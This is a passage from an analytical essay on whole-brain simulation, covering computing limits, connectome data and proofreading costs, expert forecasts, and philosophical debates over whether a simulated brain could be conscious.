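The Hungarian computer scientist János Végh thinks that limits of this kind cannot be overcome with ordinary processors. Végh (2019), in *How Amdahl’s Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, starts from a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s. If a fraction α of a task can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then k processors speed it up by

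S = 1 / ((1 − α) + α / k)

S cannot exceed 1 / (1 − α), however many processors there are. If one part in 10,000 of a task has to run on a single processor, adding processors cannot make the task run more than 10,000 times faster than it would on one.

Végh argues that brain simulations have an unusually large part that cannot run in parallel. A brain has no central clock, but a simulation advances in fixed steps, and no processor can begin a step until the previous step has ended. He assumes that each step is one millisecond long and treats it as a second clock, a million times slower than the processor's own. In a simulation lasting ten seconds, one millisecond is a ten-thousandth of the time, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 10,000.

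Végh also includes the time a processor takes to switch between tasks, which he puts at about 20,000 clock cycles. SpiNNaker, a computer built to simulate neurons, was meant to simulate 1,000 of them on each core. By Végh's calculation, the necessary switches would take about 30 million cycles every millisecond, but even a 3-gigahertz processor runs only 3 million cycles in that time. In the tests he cites, each core simulated 80 neurons.

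In 2019, Végh concluded that processor-based simulators "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", especially not in real time. Végh defines simulating the whole brain as studying processes such as plasticity, learning and development, which none of the human-scale runs has done. The conclusion would be wrong if it were about size, since IBM had simulated 530 billion neurons in 2012.

The later runs do refute part of his estimate of how well such programs can use a large computer. He expected them to reach about 1% of the computer's theoretical speed, and then to run another 100 to 1,000 times slower because of the time steps. CerebroSim reached 1.1%, so the first figure was accurate, but the further slowdown did not occur. Applying Amdahl's formula to CerebroSim's results on 4,608 and 18,432 nodes gives a limit of about 200,000 times the speed of one node. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, too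 few to come near that limit.

Végh's mistake was probably counting the time step as lost time. All processors work in parallel during a step, and only the coordination between steps delays them. A larger network also gives each processor more to do in a step, so coordination takes a smaller share of the time. A program also doesn't have to switch tasks for every neuron, since it can update thousands of them in a single loop. CerebroSim has about 7,700 neurons per core.

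He is still right about the general point that efficiency falls when more processors share the same work. CerebroSim's half-brain model ran at 93% efficiency on 9,216 nodes but only 71% on 18,432, because the computation no longer took long enough to overlap with all the communication. Schöfmann and colleagues found the same with their eight chips.

Simulations of parts of a brain can also run in real time. *Digital Twin Brain* cites a 2019 real-time simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons. In the same year, SpiNNaker reached real time on the square millimetre of cortex that had previously run 20 times slower than real time, after its users redistributed the work among its cores. None of the human-scale runs with a known speed has come close to real time.

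Simulating learning requires speed as well as storage. Lasting changes in synapses develop over hours or days, so researchers who want to study them have to simulate hours or days of activity, preferably many times over. Schöfmann and colleagues say that people who build such models aim to run them 100 times faster than real time. At the speed of their own simulation, a day of activity in 77,000 neurons would take about an hour to simulate, while at the speed of IBM's run on Sequoia, a day of activity in a human-scale network would take more than four years.

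## Igarashi's projection and the shortage of brain data

By 2024 several groups had run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. But in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), Jun Igarashi of RIKEN writes that nobody had yet simulated a whole human brain, because computers were not powerful enough and there were too few measurements of real brains. He expects a simulation of a whole mouse brain at the level of single cells around 2034, of a marmoset (a small monkey) brain around 2044, and of a human brain probably after 2044.

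Igarashi bases these dates on four trends: the growth of supercomputers, and progress in sorting brain cells into types, mapping the connections between neurons, and recording the activity of many neurons at once. Faster computers help with the last three, but the data have to come from experiments on brain tissue and living animals.

Forecasts that consider only hardware give earlier dates. By 2019, Igarashi and colleagues had simulated 6.04 billion neurons, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. They expected that the supercomputers of the 2020s could run realistic spiking networks of the whole brain. Their forecast was correct about size, since CerebroSim reached 86 billion neurons in 2026.

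Igarashi gives no year for the human brain, but his dates for the mouse and marmoset allow a rough extrapolation. A marmoset has about 635 million neurons, nine times as many as a mouse, and his date for it is ten years later, so the number of simulated neurons would double about every three years. At the same pace, the 135-fold increase from marmoset to human would take another 22 years, until around 2066. Two dates are very little to extrapolate from, and the pace could easily change.

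### Human-scale networks without human wiring

The simulations run from 2024 to 2026 do not contradict Igarashi, because they match the brain's size without using its measured wiring. CerebroSim and the Digital Brain, for example, use rules to generate individual connections. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) write that supercomputers can nearly match the brain's scale, and ask whether its size or its complexity will now be the bigger challenge.

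A fruit fly model from Berkeley, also published in 2024, has only 140,000 neurons but uses the connections that anatomists found in a real fly. According to Schons, its builders fed sugar signals into the simulated taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting firing patterns resembled recordings from flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced parts of feeding and grooming. But the researchers had to silence most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering, and the model does not simulate flight, courtship or learning.

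A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, is not enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. Researchers published the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and any computer sold since then could store a map of its 302 neurons, but no one has yet emulated the worm faithfully. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong each synapse is, which chemicals it responds to or how it changes with use.

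### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed large simulation so far covers a mouse's cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues, including Igarashi, presented it in November 2025 at SC25, a supercomputing conference. It ran on Fugaku and has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,900 synapses per neuron. Its neurons are biophysical, meaning they imitate the electrical behaviour of a cell's membrane and branches, whereas CerebroSim uses point neurons.

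The model has less than 1/3,000 as many synapses as CerebroSim. At 9 bytes per synapse, the weights and target addresses would take up 234 gigabytes, which would fit on eight of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. The model needs a supercomputer mainly because of the detail inside each neuron.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, built the model with the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and other Japanese institutions. The institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the model to study how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute says in the Tokyo university's announcement that the long-term goal is to build models of whole brains, eventually human ones (University of Electro-Communications, 2025).

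The team is more cautious about its achievement. GeekWire quotes it as saying that "much more experimental data production and model building work would need to happen" for such simulations to be biologically realistic. The largest piece of mouse brain that anatomists have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The Fugaku model has 75 times as many neurons, so its builders must have inferred most of the connections.

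### Recording every neuron

Recording neural activity is probably the furthest behind of the three kinds of measurement. Modellers need these recordings to set the values that anatomy doesn't determine, and then to test whether the finished model behaves like the brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of the worm and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. The zebrafish recordings usually take about one image per second, which is far too slow to show single spikes.

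Schons counts progress in measurements per second. In the 1980s researchers could record about five cells 200 times per second, or 1,000 measurements per second. Today they can record a million cells in a mouse about 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. These figures give a 20,000-fold gain, although he calls it thousandfold, and a doubling every 2.8 years. Recording every neuron 200 times per second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. If growth continued at this rate, researchers could record at that level in a mouse around 2052 and in a human around 2081.

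An older estimate of the trend gives much later dates. Takahashi and Jimbo (2013), in *Trends in Neural Engineering*, found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years since the late 1950s. At that pace, starting from today's million neurons, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain around 2071 and a human brain around 2147. Both calculations put the mouse well after 2034. Igarashi's date is realistic only if recording capacity grows much faster or if a simulation does not need complete recordings.

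Assuming a steady trend may also be too optimistic. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only near the surface, and every electrode damages the tissue it passes through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. This is one reason they want to start with small animals. Modellers could learn from these animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, then apply those rules to larger brains that nobody can record in full.

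This requires data on wiring and activity from the same animal, which are rare. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. When Schons wrote about it, people were still correcting the wiring map and hoped to finish in 2026.

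### The size of a human connectome

Mapping a brain's wiring produces far more data than the finished map contains. To follow the thinnest fibres, a microscope has to record blocks of tissue about 10 nanometres on a side. A millimetre is 100,000 times as long, so at one byte per block a cubic millimetre takes

(10⁵)³ × 1 byte = 10¹⁵ bytes = 1 PB

The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. Its data take up about 1.4 PB because the images are sharper within each slice. That is more than the 0.9 PB needed to store the weights and target addresses of an entire brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. People have fully proofread 104 neurons among the about 16,000 cells identified in the sample.

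The table scales these figures to whole brains, assuming volumes of 500 cubic millimetres for the mouse and 1.2 million for the human. An exabyte is 1,000 PB. The higher figures for raw images come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who probably allow two bytes per block. They also mention compression methods that reduce the data up to 128-fold.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
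| Raw images | 0.5 to 1 exabyte | 1,200 to 2,800 exabytes |
| Images compressed 128-fold | 4 to 8 PB | 9 to 22 exabytes |
| Electron microscopy at 200 million blocks per second | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |

A human connectome could therefore take up from about 1 PB to almost 3 million PB, depending on whether its makers keep only the list of connections or all the raw images. They would want to keep the images at least until they finished checking the connections. Even compressed, the images would fill the main disk storage of 60 to 150 Fugaku supercomputers.

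Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* estimates that a human connectome would take up hundreds of exabytes, which is between the compressed and raw totals. Its figure for a mouse connectome, 20,000 to 30,000 terabytes (20 to 30 PB), is much too low for raw images of the whole brain. That figure probably covers only the small section that Google and its partners are mapping, since 10 cubic millimetres at 2 to 3 PB each would give the same amount.

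The microscope-years in the table come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post written with the help of an AI model. A human brain has 1.2 × 10²¹ blocks, so one microscope imaging 200 million blocks per second would need 190,000 years. The post gives 100 to 200 million blocks per second as the range for current machines, so finishing in ten years would take between 19,000 and 38,000 electron microscopes. It estimates the cost at around $100 billion.

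Expansion microscopy could make this much cheaper. The method uses a gel to swell the tissue to about twenty times its length, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. Dyes can also mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. With today's setup, scanning a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics have achieved 56 times the speed at a lower resolution, and if they could be combined with the best tissue preparation, the total would fall to 16,000 microscope-years. The post estimates that such a scan would cost about $4 billion.

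### Proofreading and PATHFINDER

Software traces each neuron through the images, but it sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. People have to find and correct these errors, and this proofreading has been the most expensive part of the work. For a mouse connectome, E11 Bio (2024) gives costs of $300 million for imaging, about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons, and $7 to 21 billion for proofreading. E11 Bio is developing a competing method, but it took the figures from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The Wellcome Trust expected the whole project to take up to 17 years.

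These estimates are for a mammal, whose neurons are much larger than a fly's. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that 29 experts spent three years, or about 44 person-years, proofreading the wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has 166,000 neurons, so at 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading took about half an hour per neuron. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to Schons, and costs about $1,000 to proofread.

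PATHFINDER, which Google released in May 2025, reduces this work by a factor of about 80. It learned the shapes of real neurons, including how they branch and curve, from examples that people had already checked. Before joining two fragments, it scores the resulting shape and rejects the join if the shape does not look like a real neuron. In tests on axons from mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier programs.

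Schons reports that a person using PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. For the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain, this comes to

5 × 10¹¹ / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours ≈ 3,700 person-years

A later result from Google supports this figure. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) trained PATHFINDER on additional neuron shapes generated by another AI model. This reduced errors by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If 157 person-years is 4.4% of the work, all of it would take about 3,600 person-years. At $25 an hour, the rate implied by Schons's figures for a mouse neuron, proofreading a mouse brain would cost roughly $190 million instead of billions.

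This is a large advance for the field. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals, halving about every five years. At that rate, an 80-fold reduction would have taken more than three decades. Other methods also save labour. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on past corrections to the fly's wiring map and found that it could achieve 90% of the merges for 20% of the proofreading effort. E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode that lets software match pieces of the same cell.

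These tools make Igarashi's date for the mouse more plausible. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to map a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons thinks the new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

Even an 80-fold reduction is far from enough for the human brain. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading would take 18 billion hours, or nine million person-years, and cost about $450 billion. Bringing the cost below $1 billion would require roughly another 500-fold improvement. Januszewski and Rieger, who are helping to build these tools, call complete maps of mammalian brains "far out of reach". *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes the mouse connectome as nearly within reach but the human connectome as a more distant goal.

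Better proofreading also doesn't provide more recordings of brain activity. A complete map may reveal features that modellers did not expect. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, some axons form knots and whorls, which a program that fills in connections by rule would have left out. Nobody knows their cause or function. Viren Jain, who co-led the study, said in Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* that the team had not expected to find them.

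### The 2024 survey of neuroscientists

Most neuroscientists expect much slower progress than Igarashi does. Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when someone would first emulate the whole brain of a worm, of a mouse and of a human. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened. The table shows the median answers.

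| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist in the survey expects an emulation of a worm with 302 neurons eleven years after Igarashi expects a simulation of a whole mouse brain. Different definitions explain part of this gap. Igarashi's date is for a simulation at the level of single cells, which does not have to behave like a particular mouse, whereas the survey asked about a copy that nobody could tell from the original by its behaviour.

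The date for humans is imprecise because participants had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Someone who thought 2112 most likely would have had to answer 2125. The list also included "never", but only about one in ten participants thought a human emulation had less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

The sample has weaknesses too. Of the 312 people who responded, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience (7.3%). Only 230 finished the survey. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain emulation had no particular reason to take part. But probably few participants had worked on emulation, and the survey closed more than six months before Google released PATHFINDER.

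Participants also gave a median probability of 40% that a preserved brain, together with general data on its species, would be enough to create an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% when recordings made from the same brain before death were included.

### Earlier dates and what they assume about AI

Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. His forecast depends on first emulating a smaller brain, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, which he thinks is possible within three to eight years. He allows that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, and that either could cost ten times as much. The longest delay would put human emulation in the late 2090s, near the survey's median.

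His budget for the human brain depends on costs falling further. He estimates that at current prices for microscopes and storage, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion even with automated proofreading, which is more than he allows for the entire emulation.

Schons expects AI to take over nearly all proofreading, but doubts that it will speed up the rest of the work as much. The project has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, where chemical processes limit the pace. A new discovery could also add to the work, for example by showing that modellers need hundreds of kinds of molecular data for each neuron.

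*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes much more about AI. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The author thinks a human emulation is unlikely to come before AGI but could follow about a year later at the earliest. AI would design the experiments and make tracing and proofreading almost free. The remaining work is physical and includes several weeks of chemical preparation, tests on at least one complete mouse brain, and the scan itself. The author estimates that this would take at least about six months, assuming everything succeeds at the first attempt and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment, and thinks more than a year is more likely.

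In both forecasts, handling tissue limits the pace, and they differ mainly in how much of that work can be done in parallel. Scanning a human brain within a year would take about 16,000 of the faster expansion microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Nobody has yet combined the optics and tissue preparation this plan needs, so a year seems too short unless AI also solves such engineering problems very quickly.

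Working out how synapses change over hours and days may take longer than scanning the brain. An emulation needs rules for these changes if it is to learn. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after a change. Researchers could measure the changes in neurons grown in a dish instead, but these neurons take months to mature, even if a very capable AI plans the experiment. The post's author estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to 10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

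Copying a particular person would be even harder. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many brains because no single brain will provide enough, so the first human emulation would probably not have any particular person's memories.

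## Is brain-scale memory necessary or sufficient for consciousness?

Buttazzo claimed that a machine needs as much memory as a human brain to become self-aware, but that having that much memory is not enough. The first claim is probably false for consciousness in general and poorly supported for self-awareness. The second is true and hardly anyone disputes it. It is much harder to say whether a complete, accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious, because the main theories disagree and no existing test can decide between them.

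### The complexity threshold

Buttazzo supports the first claim by arguing that a network must be at least as complex as the human brain to become self-aware, and that simulating that much complexity takes 5 PB. He justifies the complexity requirement by remarking that less complex brains seem unable to produce conscious thought. His graph of consciousness against brain complexity is a step function that stays at zero up to the complexity of the human brain, then jumps to a fixed level. The graph contains no data, and he cites no research on animals.

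The argument treats self-awareness, conscious thought and consciousness as the same thing. Most philosophers use "consciousness" for something more basic. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) calls this phenomenal consciousness and distinguishes it from the processing that makes information available for reasoning and speech. Self-awareness requires a creature to represent itself, for example as an individual with a body, a past and thoughts of its own. A dog in pain may have an experience without thinking about itself, while a program that monitors its own memory use represents itself in a minimal way, probably without any experience.

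Buttazzo seems to accept that simpler kinds of experience exist. Later in the same article, he suggests that a swatting hand may look slow to a fly, which would require the fly to experience something. A fruit fly has only about 140,000 neurons, so his threshold makes most sense as a threshold for self-awareness.

### Small brains and missing cerebellums

The evidence that other animals have experiences comes mostly from behaviour that resembles ours in similar situations. Octopuses, which have about 500 million neurons, avoid a chamber where they received a painful injection and prefer one where they received a local anaesthetic. In an experiment published in 2020, crows, which have roughly 1.5 billion neurons, signalled whether they had seen a faint flash. The activity of some neurons in their forebrains matched the crow's answer more closely than the brightness of the flash, as it does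 for neurons in the human cortex. In 2024, scientists and philosophers signed a declaration that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

An animal could in principle avoid injury without feeling anything, so this evidence is not proof. But people rely on the same kind of evidence for babies, who cannot report their experiences either.

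The neuroscientist Christof Koch goes further, saying in an interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that it feels like something to be a bee, and that a bee returning with pollen might feel something akin to pleasure. A bee has about a million neurons. By Buttazzo's method, its synapses would take up 4 gigabytes, a quarter of the RAM in an ordinary personal computer. If Koch is right, experience needs about a millionth of the memory that Buttazzo considered necessary.

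The cerebellum is a problem for any threshold for consciousness based on the number of neurons. It contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, but a few people are born without one. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with no cerebellum who had learned to walk only at seven, and still walked unsteadily and slurred her speech. She was fully conscious and could describe her symptoms. One likely explanation for why consciousness doesn't depend on the cerebellum is that it consists of many similar circuits that work side by side with little exchange between them, whereas regions of the cortex constantly exchange signals.

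People can also function with half a cortex. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, usually in children. Many of these patients go on to talk, attend school and think about themselves as other people do. Based on the 2001 count of cortical synapses, the weights for half a cortex would take up about 0.33 PB. That is a fifteenth of Buttazzo's total, partly because his estimate of the number of synapses is high.

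A large number of neurons does not guarantee human self-awareness either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than six billion are in the cortex. Elephants could be above or below Buttazzo's threshold depending on which neurons count, and his argument provides no basis for choosing.

### Why theories of consciousness set no minimum size

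Many theories explain consciousness by what a system does with information. The best known is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. It developed from a 1970s design for computer programs in which specialised routines share a common "blackboard". According to the theory, most of the brain's work, such as adjusting posture, is local and unconscious. When the brain activity representing an item is strong enough, it spreads through long-range connections in the cortex, and the item becomes conscious because this spread makes it available for language, planning and memory.

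The threshold in this theory is a level of activity, not a particular number of neurons or bytes. Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) write in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* that supporters of the theory should consider any artificial system with an equivalent workspace conscious, and that some AI systems already have something similar. If the theory is taken literally, even a small program could be conscious.

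Many people find that conclusion absurd. A supporter could answer that the theory only explains which information becomes conscious in a brain that is already capable of experience. According to Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), many theories are limited in this way, describing the mechanisms of consciousness where people already believe it exists. But such a theory doesn't apply to machines, so it can't be used to set a minimum amount of memory for them.

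Higher-order theories are closer to what Buttazzo had in mind. According to them, a mental state is conscious when another of the system's states represents it. They set no minimum size either. Integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by a system's physical structure, allows some experience in networks of only a few units.

### The best case for a threshold

A defender of Buttazzo could drop the claim about experience in general and keep the one about self-awareness. Adults remember their childhood, plan for old age, worry about what others think of them and ask whether their own beliefs are true. No other animal clearly does all of this. These abilities depend on one another, since planning for old age requires a memory of the past and an idea of oneself as the same person in the future. If none of them works well until the others do, a modest increase in brain capacity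 could produce a large change in self-awareness.

Animals that recognise themselves in a mirror are weak evidence against this. Chimpanzees touch a mark on their face that they can see only in the mirror, and magpies do something similar with fewer than a billion neurons. Even the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, has passed versions of the test. The evidence is weak because an animal may learn that the body in the mirror is its own without having any idea of its past or future.

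The stronger objection is that the number of neurons varies so much between people. In studies of the cortex, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others, and nobody has suggested that those with fewer were not self-aware. Children begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at about 18 months to two years, although they have most of their neurons at birth. In between, the brain changes mainly in its organisation.

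A threshold for brains would also not translate directly into bytes, because a program can reuse one stored weight where a brain needs many synapses. A machine might achieve the same abilities with much less memory, or it might need more because its design is less efficient. We know from the human brain that its capacity is enough for self-awareness when organised in the right way, but not whether a smaller capacity would also be enough.

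### A brain under anaesthetic

Supercomputers have had more than 5 PB of memory since 2020, and nobody has proposed that this made them conscious. The brain provides better evidence for Buttazzo's second claim. Aru and colleagues point out that people lose consciousness in deep sleep or under anaesthesia even though the structure of their brains does not change. Their synapses and memories are still there, since they wake up with them. Some responses in the areas that first process sensory signals can also stay the same. Stored information is therefore not enough for consciousness, and neither are some kinds of brain activity.

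Aru and colleagues favour an explanation that involves large pyramidal neurons in the cortex. One part of each neuron receives signals from the outside world, and another receives signals from within the brain. In a conscious brain the two parts influence each other. Several anaesthetics uncouple them, so the neurons can still fire but feedback from the rest of the brain no longer affects their output.

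If this is correct, a simulation with point neurons leaves out the process that matters, because a point neuron has no separate parts. Storage would not be the obstacle to adding them, since a few compartments per neuron take only several terabytes in total.

The question of sufficiency is more interesting for a complete simulation. Such a simulation would include every connection, the relevant processes inside cells and the rules by which synapses change, and it would talk and behave like the original person. The human-scale runs so far are far from this, because their wiring is random at the level of single neurons and they cannot learn. But most people have a complete simulation in mind when they ask whether a computer with enough memory could be conscious.

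### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists think mental states depend on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. On their view, an accurate simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends the first of these views with a thought experiment. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person acts and speaks as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon.

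If silicon cannot support consciousness, the person's experience must have ended at some point. If it stopped suddenly, replacing just one of 86 billion neurons would have ended it. If it faded gradually, at some stage the person would have seen only a dull pink while sincerely insisting that they saw bright red, with nothing wrong in their reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that the experience would continue.

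In a second version, a switch transfers control back and forth between a piece of the brain and its silicon copy. If the copy produced different experiences, the person's experience would change with every flip, but they would never notice.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on biological material, a person's experience would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice. This is a fair criticism of the claim that fading is impossible, but Block must still accept that people could be wrong about every aspect of their own experience while otherwise thinking clearly.

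Others doubt that an exact replacement could exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth adds that some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties a neuron's signals to its metabolism. If the replacement behaves even slightly differently, the argument no longer shows that the experience would stay the same.

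This objection is much stronger against silicon neurons in a living brain than against a simulation, which can represent nitric oxide with additional variables. If an accurate simulation must track small molecules, it would need a hundred times as much storage by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, but Cao's argument doesn't show that it would lack consciousness.

The thought experiment also ends with 86 billion separate devices connected like neurons. A simulation on an ordinary computer has no such devices, because the same processors calculate one neuron after another. To apply the argument to software, a functionalist has to go on to combine two chips into one that does the work of both, then four into one, and so on. The person's behaviour would again stay the same at every step. Functionalists and supporters of integrated information theory disagree about whether consciousness would survive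 this last stage.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

Buttazzo accepted that a simulated thunderstorm differs from a real one, but thought neural networks were different because a network and its simulation both process information and produce the same result from the same input. In the same way, a calculator program really adds numbers. In 2008 he argued more fully that anyone who accepts that consciousness is a product of complex information processing must also accept that a program running on a single processor could be conscious.

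A commenter in the online discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* makes the same point with a simulated Atari console, on which people can play the original games.

Seth agrees about calculators. Accurately simulating a computation produces a real computation, but simulating a storm or digestion doesn't produce a real storm or real digestion. The dispute is over whether consciousness is a computation or is more like storms and digestion, and neither example can settle that. Buttazzo's argument works only for people who already accept his condition that consciousness is information processing.

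The storm example is equally limited. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that being a simulation does not by itself rule out consciousness, and that critics have to identify a structure that consciousness needs and the simulation lacks. It does not claim that current digital systems have the necessary structure.

Buttazzo held that speed does not matter to consciousness, and suggested that a brain with slower neurons might perceive the world as a film running too fast. On this view, if Izhikevich's 2005 run had been conscious, a one-second experience would have taken 50 days in the laboratory. An operator could also have paused the program halfway through and restarted it a thousand years later. Functionalists can accept that the simulated person would notice nothing, but critics take such cases as evidence that real time matters to consciousness,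 though it does not matter to arithmetic.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions for combining Chinese symbols by their shapes. The person receives questions in Chinese through a slot and follows the instructions to write answers that convince Chinese speakers outside. The person has carried out the program without understanding a word, and Searle concluded that a computer running it would not understand anything either. The argument is about understanding, but many philosophers apply it to consciousness too.

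Buttazzo replied in 2008 that the same reasoning would apply to brains. Each neuron follows physical laws and understands nothing, yet people think and feel. The person in the room is like one neuron or one processor, so we can infer little about the whole system from that person's ignorance.

Searle had anticipated this answer. He argued that a person who memorised the instructions and did all the work in their head would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He also considered a program that copies every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The person could run it by opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse. Searle thought it obvious that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

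Searle argued that a man simulating a brain by operating water valves would not produce understanding, but this is less obvious at the scale of a real brain. Even at only 4 × 10¹⁴ synaptic updates per second of brain activity, a person making one update per second would need about 13 million years to simulate one second. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a system would understand. Searle could reply that speed was never the issue, and that adding more valves does not explain how understanding arises. But nobody can yet explain how the activity of neurons produces experience either.

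Block imagined a similar case in which a hundred billion people each play the part of a neuron and exchange signals by radio. He thought it implausible that the whole group would have an experience of its own. In 2008 Buttazzo treated nearly the same idea as a real possibility, asking whether human society might be developing into a kind of nervous system, with cities as neurons and roads as connections. A single thought in such a system might take days or months, so people would find it extremely difficult to detect. Thoughtful people react in opposite ways to such similar examples, so their reactions are poor evidence for either side.

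### Integrated information theory

Koch has a more specific objection to simulated minds, based on integrated information theory, which he helped develop. The theory's main author is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). A system that can be divided into independent parts without losing anything has a Φ of zero and, on this theory, no experience.

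According to integrated information theory, the program a computer runs doesn't affect whether it is conscious. A transistor on an ordinary chip receives signals from and sends them to only a few others, while neurons in the cortex have thousands of overlapping connections. Koch therefore expects a computer's Φ to be tiny whether it calculates taxes or simulates a brain. In Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, he imagines a complete simulation of a dead person that speaks and has the person's memories. The simulation would be conscious according to global workspace theory but would feel nothing according to integrated information theory.

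Two systems can behave identically but differ in Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reproduces three networks from the literature on integrated information theory, each with three units that can be on or off. All three networks count input signals and respond after every eighth, so an outside observer couldn't tell them apart. In two of them, the units form a single integrated system, although one has a higher Φ than the other. The third splits into two smaller systems with little integration.

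Chalmers has asked supporters of integrated information theory why the simulation doesn't have a high Φ at the level of its simulated neurons, since those neurons affect one another. They answer that simulated neurons influence each other only through the processor, and Φ depends on physical causes. Neuromorphic hardware, which has physical components connected like neurons, could have a high Φ and so could be conscious under the theory. Brain-scale memory would then be irrelevant, because a petabyte in ordinary memory chips contributes almost nothing to Φ.

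The theory has serious problems. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that simple, regular networks of logic gates, if large enough, could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that a large grid of this kind would be conscious, which critics took as a reason to reject the theory. Researchers also cannot calculate the exact Φ of a brain or a modern chip, because the number of ways to divide a system grows too fast with its size. Koch therefore inferred his verdict on computers from their architecture and from much smaller examples.

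### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth, who directs a consciousness research centre at the University of Sussex, argues that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are. He calls this view biological naturalism. He does not think life has to be based on carbon, but he doubts that any program on a conventional computer would be conscious.

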